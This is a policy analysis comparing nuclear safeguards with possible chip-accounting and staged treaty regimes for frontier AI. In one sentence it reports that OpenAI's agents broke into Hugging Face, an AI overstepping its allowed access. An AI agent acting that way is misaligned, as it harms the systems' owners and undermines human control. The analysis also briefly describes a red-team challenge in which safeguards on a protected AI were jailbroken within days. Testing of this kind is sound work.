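After the Gulf War the UN Security Council gave the IAEA much wider rights in Iraq, and inspectors found a large nuclear weapons programme. Before the war, they had been visiting two reactors and a fuel laboratory at Tuwaitha, a research centre near Baghdad. Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and tested equipment for enriching uranium (raising its share of uranium-235) in other buildings on the same site. Iraq was building larger plants elsewhere.

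Iraq broke its safeguards agreement by hiding nuclear material, but it had no duty to report much of the rest of its program. It produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate domestically, at a stage the accounting did not cover. Its foreign suppliers did not have to tell the IAEA about the centrifuge parts and power supplies they sold. Several of its largest plants were still too far from completion for the 180-day rule to apply. At least one government already suspected the site at Tarmiya, but Rosenthal and colleagues doubted that the IAEA could have followed up a tip about it without much stronger evidence.

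North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. The government declared that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one batch. Inspectors wiped surfaces inside the equipment, and the particles they collected showed that there had been several batches. The United States then supplied satellite images of two disguised structures nearby that seemed to hold radioactive waste. In 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, formally asked for a special inspection. North Korea refused, even after the agency's governing board demanded access, and threatened to leave the NPT. The board reported the case to the Security Council, which could not compel North Korea to comply. Direct talks with Washington eventually produced a freeze on the declared plants.

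Inspectors thus caught a false declaration using the existing agreement, but it helped that the undeclared work had taken place at or beside plants they were already allowed to enter.

South Africa's case shows how much access inspectors can need to judge whether a country's declared inventory is complete. South Africa joined the NPT in 1991 without mentioning that it had built six nuclear weapons and taken them apart. Inspectors asked about gaps in the inventory and about an old test shaft in the Kalahari Desert, hidden beneath a concrete pad. In 1993 the government disclosed the programme. It let inspectors visit any relevant place and interview former staff, and the IAEA found no sign that the inventory was incomplete.

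### A reform at two speeds

The IAEA sorted possible reforms by whether it already had the legal authority to carry them out, and began with those it could make at once. In November 1991 Blix put the first of these to the Board of Governors, the 35 states that decide most safeguards questions. In late 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2, a two-year study of the remaining reforms, with field trials in 12 countries.

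| Measure | Date of board decision | Consent needed |
|---|---|---|
| Confirming the right to special inspections | February 1992 | None |
| Design information when a state decides to build a plant, instead of 180 days before it receives nuclear material | February 1992 | A change to each state's technical arrangements |
| Reports of exports of nuclear equipment | February 1993 | Voluntary |
| Environmental samples at declared sites, satellite images, remote monitoring, analysis of public information | June 1995 | None |
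| Wider declarations and access (the Additional Protocol) | May 1997 | A new agreement with each state |

In March 1995 the IAEA's board confirmed that the purpose of comprehensive safeguards agreements was to verify both correctness and completeness. It could say so because the 1972 text covered all nuclear material. Some measures still went beyond that text, and the IAEA's staff advised against reading more authority into the agreements than the words clearly implied. They also warned that a state could withdraw permission it had given voluntarily.

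In May 1995 the IAEA staff therefore divided the remaining proposals into Part 1, which existing agreements allowed, and Part 2, which needed new legal authority. The board let Part 1 go ahead the following month. The kind of sampling that had exposed North Korea became routine at declared sites while governments were still arguing over Part 2. If the IAEA had presented everything as one package, the least controversial measures would have been delayed by at least two more years, and each state would then have had to sign before they applied to it.

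The arguments over Part 2 were mostly about cost, industry and fairness. Developing countries feared that new inspections would use up money meant for technical assistance. Brazil pointed out that one of its plants bought equipment from at least a hundred private companies, and asked whether inspectors would visit them all. Germany resisted until President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl. In the board's debate of June 1996, 28 of the 32 states that spoke asked whether the rules would apply to everyone.

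In response, the nuclear powers agreed to accept some or all of the measures themselves. The United States accepted all of them, while China and Russia accepted only those concerning their dealings with states without nuclear weapons. Rosenthal and colleagues judged that the Protocol could not have passed without these offers.

Negotiators also narrowed the text to reach a compromise. Early drafts would have covered equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and industrial or military sites near nuclear ones. The negotiators dropped both, and replaced verified reports of imports and exports with reports of exports alone. A committee open to all IAEA members worked on the draft from July 1996 to April 1997, and the board approved the result in May, six years after the discoveries in Iraq.

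### What the Additional Protocol gives inspectors

The Additional Protocol is an agreement that a state signs in addition to its safeguards agreement. It covers activities that point to a weapons programme even if they involve no uranium or plutonium.

| Subject | Routine practice before 1991 | Under the Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Other buildings on a declared nuclear site | No access | Description of each building, and access to any of them, sometimes at two hours' notice |
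| Uranium mines | No regular reports on production | Location and output, with access |
| Nuclear research without nuclear material | No reports | Reports, and access to settle a question |
| Factories that make enrichment equipment | No reports | Scale of production, and access to settle a question |
| Exports of specialised nuclear equipment | No reports | Reports every three months |
| Anywhere else in the country | Special inspection only | Environmental samples at a place the IAEA names, or another way of answering its question |

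States must also describe their general plans for the nuclear fuel cycle over the next ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*. Inspectors can compare these plans with what they later see. If a state reports no work on centrifuges but a foreign supplier reports selling it centrifuge parts, the agency can ask the state to explain the sale.

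The new access has limits. Inspectors normally give 24 hours' notice, and a state may conceal commercial secrets or sensitive equipment during the visit. The IAEA said in a 2002 booklet that visits under the Protocol should be "neither mechanistic nor systematic", so inspectors go where they have a reason to, rather than touring every site on a schedule.

For a state without the Additional Protocol, the IAEA normally concludes only that declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use. If a state has the Protocol, the agency can eventually reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remains in peaceful use. It can then reduce some routine inspections, a practical reward for openness.

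Reaching the broader conclusion takes time. In June 2026 the European Union's diplomatic service reported that the IAEA had reached it for 75 states and was still evaluating 63 others with both agreements in force (EEAS, 2026). Nuclear Engineering International also gave a figure of 75 for 2024.

### Who has joined

Australia was the first to sign the Additional Protocol, in September 1997. By September 2002, 64 states had signed, but only 27 had the Protocol in force or were applying it provisionally, according to the IAEA's booklet. Rosenthal and colleagues counted 85 such states without nuclear weapons in March 2009. In June 2026 Japan's mission in Vienna said 140 states had both a comprehensive agreement and a Protocol in force. India and the five nuclear powers in the NPT have protocols of their own, which brings the total to 146.

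About a quarter of the states without nuclear weapons still have no Additional Protocol in force. Most of them have little nuclear activity. The more important holdouts are Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Syria, none of which has signed. Algeria signed in 2018 but has not brought its Protocol into force, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, which runs to the end of 2024. Only Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Guinea and Somalia have joined since then.

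Hiroshima for Peace reports that Brazil objects on principle to making a voluntary measure the standard for safeguards. The draft final document of an NPT review conference similarly called joining the Additional Protocol a "sovereign decision" of each state. Egypt has long refused to accept more inspections while Israel remains outside the NPT.

Even small changes to safeguards have been slow when each state had to agree to them. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that an exemption for countries with very little nuclear material was a weakness, and it approved a new text. According to the IAEA, 15 states still had the old text in 2024.

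### Iran's signature and withdrawal

Iran has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force since May 1974. It signed the Additional Protocol in December 2003, after a secret enrichment project was exposed, and applied it voluntarily without ratifying it. It stopped applying the protocol in February 2006, when the IAEA board voted to report its case to the Security Council.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran began provisionally applying the Protocol again in January 2016 and agreed to seek ratification later. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that ratification would have kept the wider access in place after the deal's other limits ran out. The United States left the deal in May 2018, and Iran began to reduce its compliance a year later. According to a timeline by the American broadcaster KVIA, Iran wrote to the IAEA on 15 February 2021 that it would stop applying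 the Protocol eight days later.

Provisional application gave inspectors wider access within months of the deal, but Iran could end it by sending a letter. The 1992 rule on early design information was also weaker than it looked, since Iran accepted it only in 2003 and stopped applying it in 2007 and again in 2021. The IAEA maintains that no state can suspend the rule on its own.

The older agreement is still binding, but it has not kept inspectors in Iran's main plants. The IAEA has had no access to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed in June 2025. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) reported on a confidential IAEA document from November. The agency's last figure for Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent was 440.9 kg, which contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant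 quantities. Inspectors should normally check such material every month. The document also said the agency did not know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran had told the agency about the plant shortly before the bombing, and inspectors had to cancel their first visit on the day the strikes began.

On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and pressed it to readmit inspectors (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran had said earlier that month that it could not discuss inspections while President Trump was threatening further attacks. It had also asked the IAEA to keep what it learned confidential. Foreign governments had several sources of information about Iran's plants, so its declarations may have mattered little to the targeting. Still, the attacks give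 governments more reason to fear that an attacker would use a list of their data centres to choose targets.

### What carries over to chips

The comparison with AI is strongest at the point of supply. Weapons-grade material and advanced chips both take rare equipment and large plants to make, so inspectors can start with a small number of producers. Chips are easier to account for than uranium because they can be counted individually and have serial numbers. If inspectors find 317 chips where there should be 320, they know three are missing, whereas a shortfall at a uranium plant may come from material left in the pipes or errors in weighing.

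Safeguards also show how a limited first stage can support later ones. By 1991 the IAEA had laboratories, trained inspectors and agreements in force with most countries that had nuclear plants. Its early reforms used visits that inspectors were already entitled to make. In North Korea, inspectors took the swipe samples at a plant they could enter only because the government had declared it. Similarly, an AI inspectorate that began by counting chips would already have people on site, with a legal right to be there, when better tools arrived.

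The Iraqi case shows the danger of starting with checks on declared items only. For 19 years after the IAEA published the 1972 model, the agency's routine work concentrated on what states had chosen to declare, and its clean reports could reassure people about activities inspectors had not checked. The limits on inspectors might have lasted much longer if a war had not exposed Iraq's programme. A chip registry could do the same harm if governments took "every declared chip is present" to mean "there are no secret clusters".

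Like the IAEA, an AI body could issue two-level findings in its first year, stating separately whether a country's declared chips are accounted for and whether the body has adequate grounds to rule out undeclared ones. For most countries the second answer would be "not yet" for some time. Saying so would be honest and would show governments what further access they were missing.

Some of the agency's best later sources came from outside the inspected country, including exporters' reports and other states' satellite images. An AI body could ask for both from the start. Chipmakers' sales records would serve the same purpose as the export reports that were missing in Iraq's case, and obtaining them would require the supplier's consent rather than the buyer's. Intelligence would be more contentious. India warned in the 1990s that such information could be abused, and Beijing would have similar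 reasons to distrust American images of Chinese data centres. The inspectorate would need the right to receive such material and staff able to assess it independently.

Voluntary adoption is the least encouraging part of the Protocol's record. The Protocol is now close to a norm, but almost 30 years after its approval, several of the states where inspectors most want more access remain outside it. An optional second stage for AI would probably have the same problem. Most states that accepted it would have few chips or nothing to hide, while a state with a secret cluster could decline without breaking any rule.

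### Where chips and models differ from uranium

Material accounting works because stolen uranium is missing from the plant's inventory, so a theft of 25 kg leaves a 25 kg shortfall. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file in place, and an inventory would show no loss. Accounting can therefore track chips but not the models trained on them, and a regime meant to control models has to rely on security around the weights or on rules about their release.

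Uranium's enrichment level separates civilian from military use fairly well. Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 per cent, while weapons use about 90 per cent. Dust particles can also show what a plant enriched or reprocessed years earlier. Chips have no comparable grade or residue. After an operator has deleted its logs, a cluster that trained a dangerous model looks the same as one that ran weather forecasts. Power bills and network records may offer clues, but they are far weaker evidence than the particles that contradicted North Korea.

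Chips also age much faster than nuclear material. Plutonium-239, the isotope used in weapons, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a small amount missing from South Africa's first inventory would have mattered almost indefinitely. AI chips wear out or become uneconomic within several years, so some of the chips a registry missed at the start would gradually stop mattering. But if their useful life is five years, owners would replace their chips almost four times in the 19 years between the 1972 model and the discoveries in Iraq, and inspectors would have to renew nearly the whole register each time.

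The threshold for a significant loss would also change over time for AI. The IAEA has used 25 kg of uranium-235 as its yardstick for decades, because the physics of a bomb does not change. The equivalent for AI would be the number of chips that can train a dangerous model in a given time. If the computation needed falls threefold each year, as assumed earlier, a threshold of 32,000 H100s today would fall to about 400 in four years. Inspectors who set their sampling to catch the loss of 32,000 chips could soon miss much smaller losses that were still enough to train a dangerous model.

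Reform as slow as that of nuclear safeguards would therefore do more harm in AI. Six years passed between the discoveries in Iraq and the approval of the Protocol, and another five before 27 states were applying it. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would grow 64-fold in the first six years. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) similarly notes that chemical weapons inspection procedures from 1997 still largely work because the weapons have barely changed, while AI's abilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months.

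They also identified a staffing problem. International inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The IAEA recruits from fields where private employers offer fewer alternatives. An AI inspectorate could use ordinary auditors to count chips, but it would struggle to keep people who could tell whether a training log was false.

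The deepest difference may be political. The NPT required most of its members to accept inspection but exempted five, including the two countries that matter most for AI, the United States and China. Safeguards therefore give little evidence about whether either would admit foreign inspectors to its most valuable sites. The missile treaties are a better guide. Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 33 arms control treaties and found that bilateral agreements used the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the time. Multilateral agreements used inspectors from an international institution 47 per cent of the time, about ten times the rate in bilateral agreements. The United States and China would probably start by inspecting each other, and an agency modelled on the IAEA would become more useful as other countries joined.

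For a wider treaty, Andersson Sundén and colleagues proposed a new organisation that would monitor computing continuously and keep on-site inspection as a backstop. Unexplained readings would trigger an inspection automatically, because governments seldom make formal accusations against a country that a great power protects. An automatic trigger would have spared Blix the decision to confront North Korea in 1993, but North Korea could still have refused to admit inspectors.

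## How a regime moves from one stage to the next

Governments approved the IAEA's Additional Protocol in 1997, after a war had exposed Iraq's weapons programme. Nobody had planned it when the agency wrote its first safeguards rules in 1961. Researchers who design AI regimes usually describe later stages in advance, but most say little about what would make governments move on to them.

### The published plans

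The most ambitious plan is a complete draft treaty from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs, and the paper describes six stages that could lead there. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) outlines an international agency that starts with testing and a separate agreement that starts with a chip registry.

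*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a roadmap for the UN that includes a common testing framework. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a treaty that would require developers to pause if tests revealed unacceptable risks. A treaty that limits AI also needs a way to relax the limits, a problem that *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines.

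| Plan | First stage | Later stages | What starts the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI) | US-Chinese declaration on forbidden uses; each country starts tracking chips | Confidential reports and notice of training runs, then a ban on large runs | Growing political will |
| Belfield's agency | National institutes test leading models | Shared methods, common standards, monitoring, then data-centre inspections | Pressure to close loopholes and stop free-riding |
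| Belfield's chip agreement | Chip registry | Custody records and audits, security features on chips, then refusal of chips to outsiders | Not specified, but the last stage needs the agency |
| Camelli and de Mooij (UN) | Consultations on six topics | Expert discussions, then negotiation of a text | The calendar, at months 6 and 18 |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits, cloud reporting and incident reports within each country | Treaty with a FLOP threshold, tests and a duty to pause | Evidence of harm that changes opinion |
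| Finke | Cap on training computation | Agreed conditions for raising the cap | A fixed date, after five years |

### MIRI's six stages

Scher and colleagues offer their stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. In stage one, the American and Chinese leaders would declare that they will avoid certain uses of AI and will not be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, financial systems, healthcare networks or elections. Each country would also begin tracking chips and AI research and declare a limited part of what it found.

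In stage two, the two sides would also share confidential information. Once a year, each would tell the other what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they run on and where its data centres are, but would keep weights and algorithms to itself. Each would also give notice of training runs and deployments above an agreed size. Other countries could join voluntarily, using the same reporting formats.

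In stage three, the two governments would lead negotiations to ban large training runs, move chips into monitored sites and limit research. Meanwhile, they would test ways of checking what chips compute. The treaty would take effect in stage four. The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval from American and Chinese inspectors for runs above 10²². States would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites.

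Stage five would use the time gained to work out how to safely develop superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at all cognitive tasks. It would also address problems such as unemployment and the concentration of power. In stage six, the world would put the solutions into practice.

Under this scheme, Washington and Beijing are partway through stage one. They have agreed that people should control nuclear launches, and the incident channel they announced in September resembles the communication links of stage two. Moving from stage two to stage four would be a much larger change than any they have made so far. If the notice rule started at 10²⁶ FLOP, it would apply to runs that take about 32,000 H100s for 90 days. The ban starts at 10²⁴ FLOP, which about 320 H100s could reach in the same time. A government that had agreed to give notice of its largest runs would have to end them,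 along with many smaller ones. Scher and colleagues expect leaders to accept this once they understand the danger, but the stages include no event or date that would force the decision.

### Plans that begin with tests or chips

Belfield's agency would grow out of cooperation between national testing institutes. The institutes would test the leading models, compare results and agree on methods, which summits would then turn into common standards. Monitoring would begin with checks on whether companies had published the safety policies they promised. Inspections would come last and cover only randomly chosen chips in the largest clusters. The institutes did begin testing, but the next stage relies on sharing results, which suffered a setback this year when US officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

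The chip agreement could start with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Each holder of a chip would then be responsible for it until the next holder took over, so a missing chip could be traced to a particular firm. In the last stage, members would refuse to sell large quantities of advanced chips to states that the agency had not found compliant. This rule is modeled on the NPT, which restricts nuclear exports to countries without safeguards.

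The agency would supply the standards, and the chip agreement would supply the penalty. Belfield thought an agency of US allies without China was the more likely outcome. Such an agency would be easier to start, but the penalty would fall on buyers of Western chips and have little effect on a country that makes its own. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, instead proposes starting with bilateral arrangements that let governments oversee AI companies, while preparing a wider institution.

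Camelli and de Mooij propose the clearest timetable. Governments would spend six months agreeing on the topics, a year holding expert discussions and six months negotiating a text for the General Assembly. The first of six annexes would contain common tests, shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. None of the six covers chip reporting. The annex on computing power deals with access for poorer countries, through regional centres and a voluntary fund, which suits the governments that ranked capacity-building as their top priority before the Geneva meeting.

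The Global Dialogue would need a new mandate from the General Assembly to negotiate the final text, because it has no authority to negotiate commitments. The dates are also a problem. If the proposal's 24-month calendar began when the proposal came out in January 2026, negotiation of the final text would start in July 2027, two months after the last session that the Dialogue's current mandate covers.

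Scholefield and colleagues would start inside each country, with audits of developers' security and management, reports from cloud companies on their customers, and reports of harm caused by AI. They expected that governments might act only after concrete harm, and saw the harm reports as a way to build support for a treaty. Under that treaty, AI safety institutes would set a FLOP threshold and test models above it during development. If the institutes found a model's risk unacceptable, governments would have to make the developer pause.

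Most of these plans introduce the power to stop a company only at a late stage. Finke reverses the order because AI develops so quickly. That plan caps training computation from the start and gives a new organisation five years to propose when to raise the cap. Governments would not have to wait for a second agreement before any rule became binding, but they would have to accept the most demanding obligation first.

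### Dates and triggers

A date in a treaty can start the next stage, end the whole agreement or merely require a meeting. The effect depends mainly on what happens if governments disagree when the date arrives. Suppose each of two governments has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to go ahead, independently of the other. If the next stage needs both to agree, the chance that it starts is

0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent

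If it starts unless both agree to postpone it, the chance is

1 − 0.3 × 0.3 = 91 per cent

The true figure would be lower, because an unwilling government could withdraw or refuse to comply. Governments would also anticipate the effect and bargain harder before signing. Still, an automatic start puts the burden on whoever wants a delay.

An expiry date works the other way. Under Finke's proposal, if the parties cannot agree on conditions after five years, they may extend the treaty by two years or end it. A government that wanted to end the cap would only have to refuse to agree. Finke also warned that developers who expected a treaty to lapse would prepare to expand, and that lobbyists would focus on the renewal date.

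A trigger starts the next stage when a specified event happens, rather than on a set date. For example, a treaty could say that inspections begin within 60 days once testers in either country find that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Such a clause needs a measurable event, someone to judge whether it has happened, and an agreed response. It also gives countries a reason to hide the event, because the country whose developer first builds such a model would learn of it first and have the most to lose by reporting it. Setting a date by which inspections begin even if no one has reported the event would limit what a government could gain by staying silent.

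Incidents are harder to hide, and they have already prompted governments to act. Washington proposed its alert channel two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But an incident trigger starts the next stage only after harm has occurred. A period without incidents is also weak evidence for relaxing limits, because models trained without the limits could still prove dangerous, as Finke noted. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause incidents deliberately.

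Precise conditions for relaxing limits can still be misleading. Finke described a test in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. Nobody succeeded in every one of the ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that raised its cap after the first result would have done so too soon.

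### Who may change the numbers

FLOP thresholds need frequent revision, and a treaty amendment is usually too slow for that. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed start anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, so the first threshold would be partly a guess. Under one proposal, states would review it once a year in Geneva, while other researchers recommended a review every couple of months. If the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the threshold would be out of date by a factor of 3 at each annual review, or about 1.2 if reviews took place every two months.

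Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would do this work. Its director could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of cluster that states must declare and the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The United States and China would both have to approve the change for it to last beyond 30 days. Ordinary progress is only about 10 per cent a month at the assumed rate, so the emergency power matters mainly for sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that one such jump, the invention of the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2.

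A body that needs unanimous approval can still deadlock. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which countries coordinate controls on arms and dual-use exports, members decide by consensus, and critics accuse Russia of blocking updates to the control lists, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024). Letting a technical body set thresholds has another limit when a country makes its own chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in devices that enforce agreed rules. A country with its own plants could stop fitting those devices whenever it disliked a new threshold, so governments would have to keep renegotiating thresholds whatever the technical body decided.

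Review conferences handle broader changes. MIRI's draft schedules one every three years, though MIRI accepts that the interval may need to be shorter. At their current pace, METR's time horizons would grow about a thousandfold between conferences. The NPT's members meet every five years and have never amended the treaty. They can use their conferences to interpret it and put pressure on governments, but anything stronger needs a separate agreement.

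### Optional steps and access to chips

An optional protocol lets willing states go further without waiting for the rest. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, for example, combines a general treaty with separate protocols, one of which bans blinding lasers. But states can also decline, and under the IAEA's Additional Protocol, those can be the countries inspectors most want to visit. Between only two powers, an optional stage has little value, because neither would want to accept it alone.

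Access to chips can give reluctant states a reason to accept the next stage. Under MIRI's draft, chip sales to members would normally be approved and sales to outsiders refused. Members would need unanimous approval from the executive council, initially the United States and China, to buy chipmaking machines, because a country could otherwise join, build its own plants and then leave. Members have to keep earning access to chips, since chips go out of date quickly and companies need each new generation.

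Belfield acknowledged that such a system could resemble the NPT's unequal division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. It might anger large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. For China, the reward would have to be relief from American export controls, which Washington has kept out of the talks. That relief will lose value as Chinese chip output grows, so it is worth more at an early stage.

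### The Montreal Protocol's ratchet

The ozone treaties combined several of these devices. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed states to study the problem and cooperate, but did not limit any chemical. In 1987 the Montreal Protocol set limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, and on halons, used in fire extinguishers. Industrial countries had to freeze their CFC use at its 1986 level, then cut it by 20 per cent from 1993 and by 50 per cent from 1998. The text that governments ratified already included these later cuts.

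The Protocol also required the parties to reassess its limits in 1990 and at least every four years afterwards, using reports from expert panels. At the first reassessment, in London in June 1990, they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

Two procedures made this possible. An *adjustment* tightens the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers. The parties try to reach consensus but can adopt an adjustment by a qualified majority. It then binds all of them six months after formal notice, without new ratification. An *amendment* adds new chemicals or institutions and binds only the states that ratify it. In London the parties adopted one of each on the same day. The adjustment on CFCs took effect in March 1991. The amendment, which added other chemicals and a fund to help developing countries, took effect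 in August 1992.

An AI treaty could borrow this division, using adjustments to change FLOP thresholds and cluster sizes, and amendments to add new duties. It could hardly borrow the voting rule, because neither the United States nor China would let a majority of other states limit its AI developers. Stages that start automatically are more plausible, since each government would have agreed to them at the beginning.

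Unusual conditions also helped the ozone regime tighten its rules. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 and soon tied it to CFCs. Members of the ozone treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and developing countries got ten extra years to comply. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and it was already developing substitutes that a ban would help it sell. A ban on large training runs would not give leading AI developers a comparable product to sell. Chip reporting is somewhat closer to the ozone case, because few companies make the chips and inspectors can count them.

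### The failed protocol on biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention also had regular review conferences and a group of experts, but it never got a ratchet. After the experts reported on possible ways to check compliance, a conference in 1994 set up a group to negotiate a binding protocol. The next review conference urged the group to finish before the following one, due in late 2001.

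The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text in spring 2001. States would have declared certain laboratories and factories, received visits to randomly selected ones, and accepted investigations if another member accused them. On 25 July the United States rejected the text and said that redrafting could not save it, arguing that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. Belfield noted that the American drug industry had lobbied against a protocol in the 1990s for fear of losing trade secrets. The group worked by consensus, so the talks stopped. At the review conference in December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate, and the meeting broke off for a year without agreement.

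The deadline had little force because missing it only left the existing convention in place without inspections, which the United States preferred to the draft. The subject was also harder than CFCs, because a declaration of tons produced is fairly clear, while a fermenter may serve a vaccine maker or a weapons programme. Testing AI models is more like inspecting a biology laboratory than counting tons, because it is also intrusive, exposes commercial secrets and gives ambiguous results. If negotiators left model testing to later talks with no consequence for failure, they would repeat the arrangement that failed in 2001.

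### What states can do between stages

A staged regime gives a state time to prepare for checks that have not yet begun. Scher and colleagues considered letting states declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents within 10 days and those above 10,000 in the following 30 days, with smaller ones later. This would match the order in which intelligence services can find them. But they warned that the delay could give states more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. A government could split a large cluster among smaller sites while inspectors were still checking the biggest ones.

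A government that accepts chip reports now and expects inspections in 2030 can build unreported sites in the meantime. Adopting all the obligations at once would only partly solve this, because states would learn what was coming as soon as negotiations began. Governments can reduce the risk more by starting with steps that need no warning, such as having chipmakers record serial numbers and buyers before the talks start.

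### The objection from pace

Verification has usually come decades after the first agreement on a subject. The table compares the first step on each subject with the later step that added strong checks or, for ozone, a complete phase-out.

| Subject | First step | Stronger step | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Geneva Protocol, 1925 | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 68 |
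| Nuclear safeguards | First IAEA rules, 1961 | Additional Protocol, 1997 | 36 |
| Nuclear tests | Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Inspection of underground tests, 1990 | 27 |
| Long-range missiles | SALT I, 1972 | START I, 1991 | 19 |
| Ozone layer | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Complete phase-out of CFCs, 1990 | 3 |
| Biological weapons | Convention, 1972 | None | 54 so far |

Only the ozone interval is short enough for current AI forecasts. In 2025, Scher and colleagues cited median forecasts between 2028 and 2033 for AI that automates AI research. The AI Futures Project's forecasters said in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue more generally in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can alter global security faster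 than states can design regulations.

Later stages would also be harder to carry out. While no dangerous model exists, a regime can concentrate on large training runs. Scher and colleagues argued that once a developer has trained a model that could cause a catastrophe just by being run, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive checks.

Political opportunities can also close. Wan and colleagues counted 17 new arms control agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The biological weapons protocol reached its final text in 2001, just after that run of agreements ended. A plan that leaves inspections to a second agreement depends on governments still being willing to accept them by then.

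Most of the time in these intervals passed while governments were unwilling to agree, so the intervals do not show that strong agreements need decades of work. Negotiators finished the 1963 test ban in ten days, and the committee that drafted the Additional Protocol took less than a year. The objection is therefore strongest against plans that wait for political will to grow between stages, as MIRI's six stages do. But any regime will have some stages that would take years even if every government agreed today, because engineers still have to build devices that can check what chips compute.

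### Drafting the whole regime now

Governments could instead negotiate one treaty now and activate it in parts. Separate annexes would set out the duties on chips, tests and use, and each would take effect on a set date or when a trigger was met. The European AI Act and the Montreal Protocol's schedule of cuts both worked roughly like this. Governments would then have to ratify only once, while they were willing. MIRI's draft is already nearly in this form, though its full articles and technical annexes still have to be written. The draft is meant to provide a text that is ready if leaders suddenly become alarmed.

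Disagreement over the hardest annex of an AI treaty could delay the easiest one. The IAEA avoided this problem in 1995 by separating the reforms it could make immediately from those that needed new consent. An AI treaty could do the same by leaving out whatever governments can already do alone or by joint statement, such as keeping chip sales records and promising human control of nuclear launches. The text would also become outdated during the negotiations, so the testing annexes would have to allow the pass marks to be adjusted later.

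Governments would also want a way out, because they could not yet estimate how burdensome their duties would be. Finke recommended allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre. This would give members some time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice and obliges a departing state to hand over or disable its large clusters, which goes beyond any precedent MIRI found. The shorter notice would make the treaty easier to sign but also easier to leave.

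The condition for activating an annex needs as much care as the annex itself. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force because it lacks nine required ratifications, although its monitoring stations already work. If an AI testing annex could take effect only when every party declared the tests ready, any one of them could block it indefinitely. Blocking it would be harder if a technical body decided when the tests met a standard written into the treaty, and if the annex took effect on a fixed date even without that decision, unless the parties agreed to postpone it.
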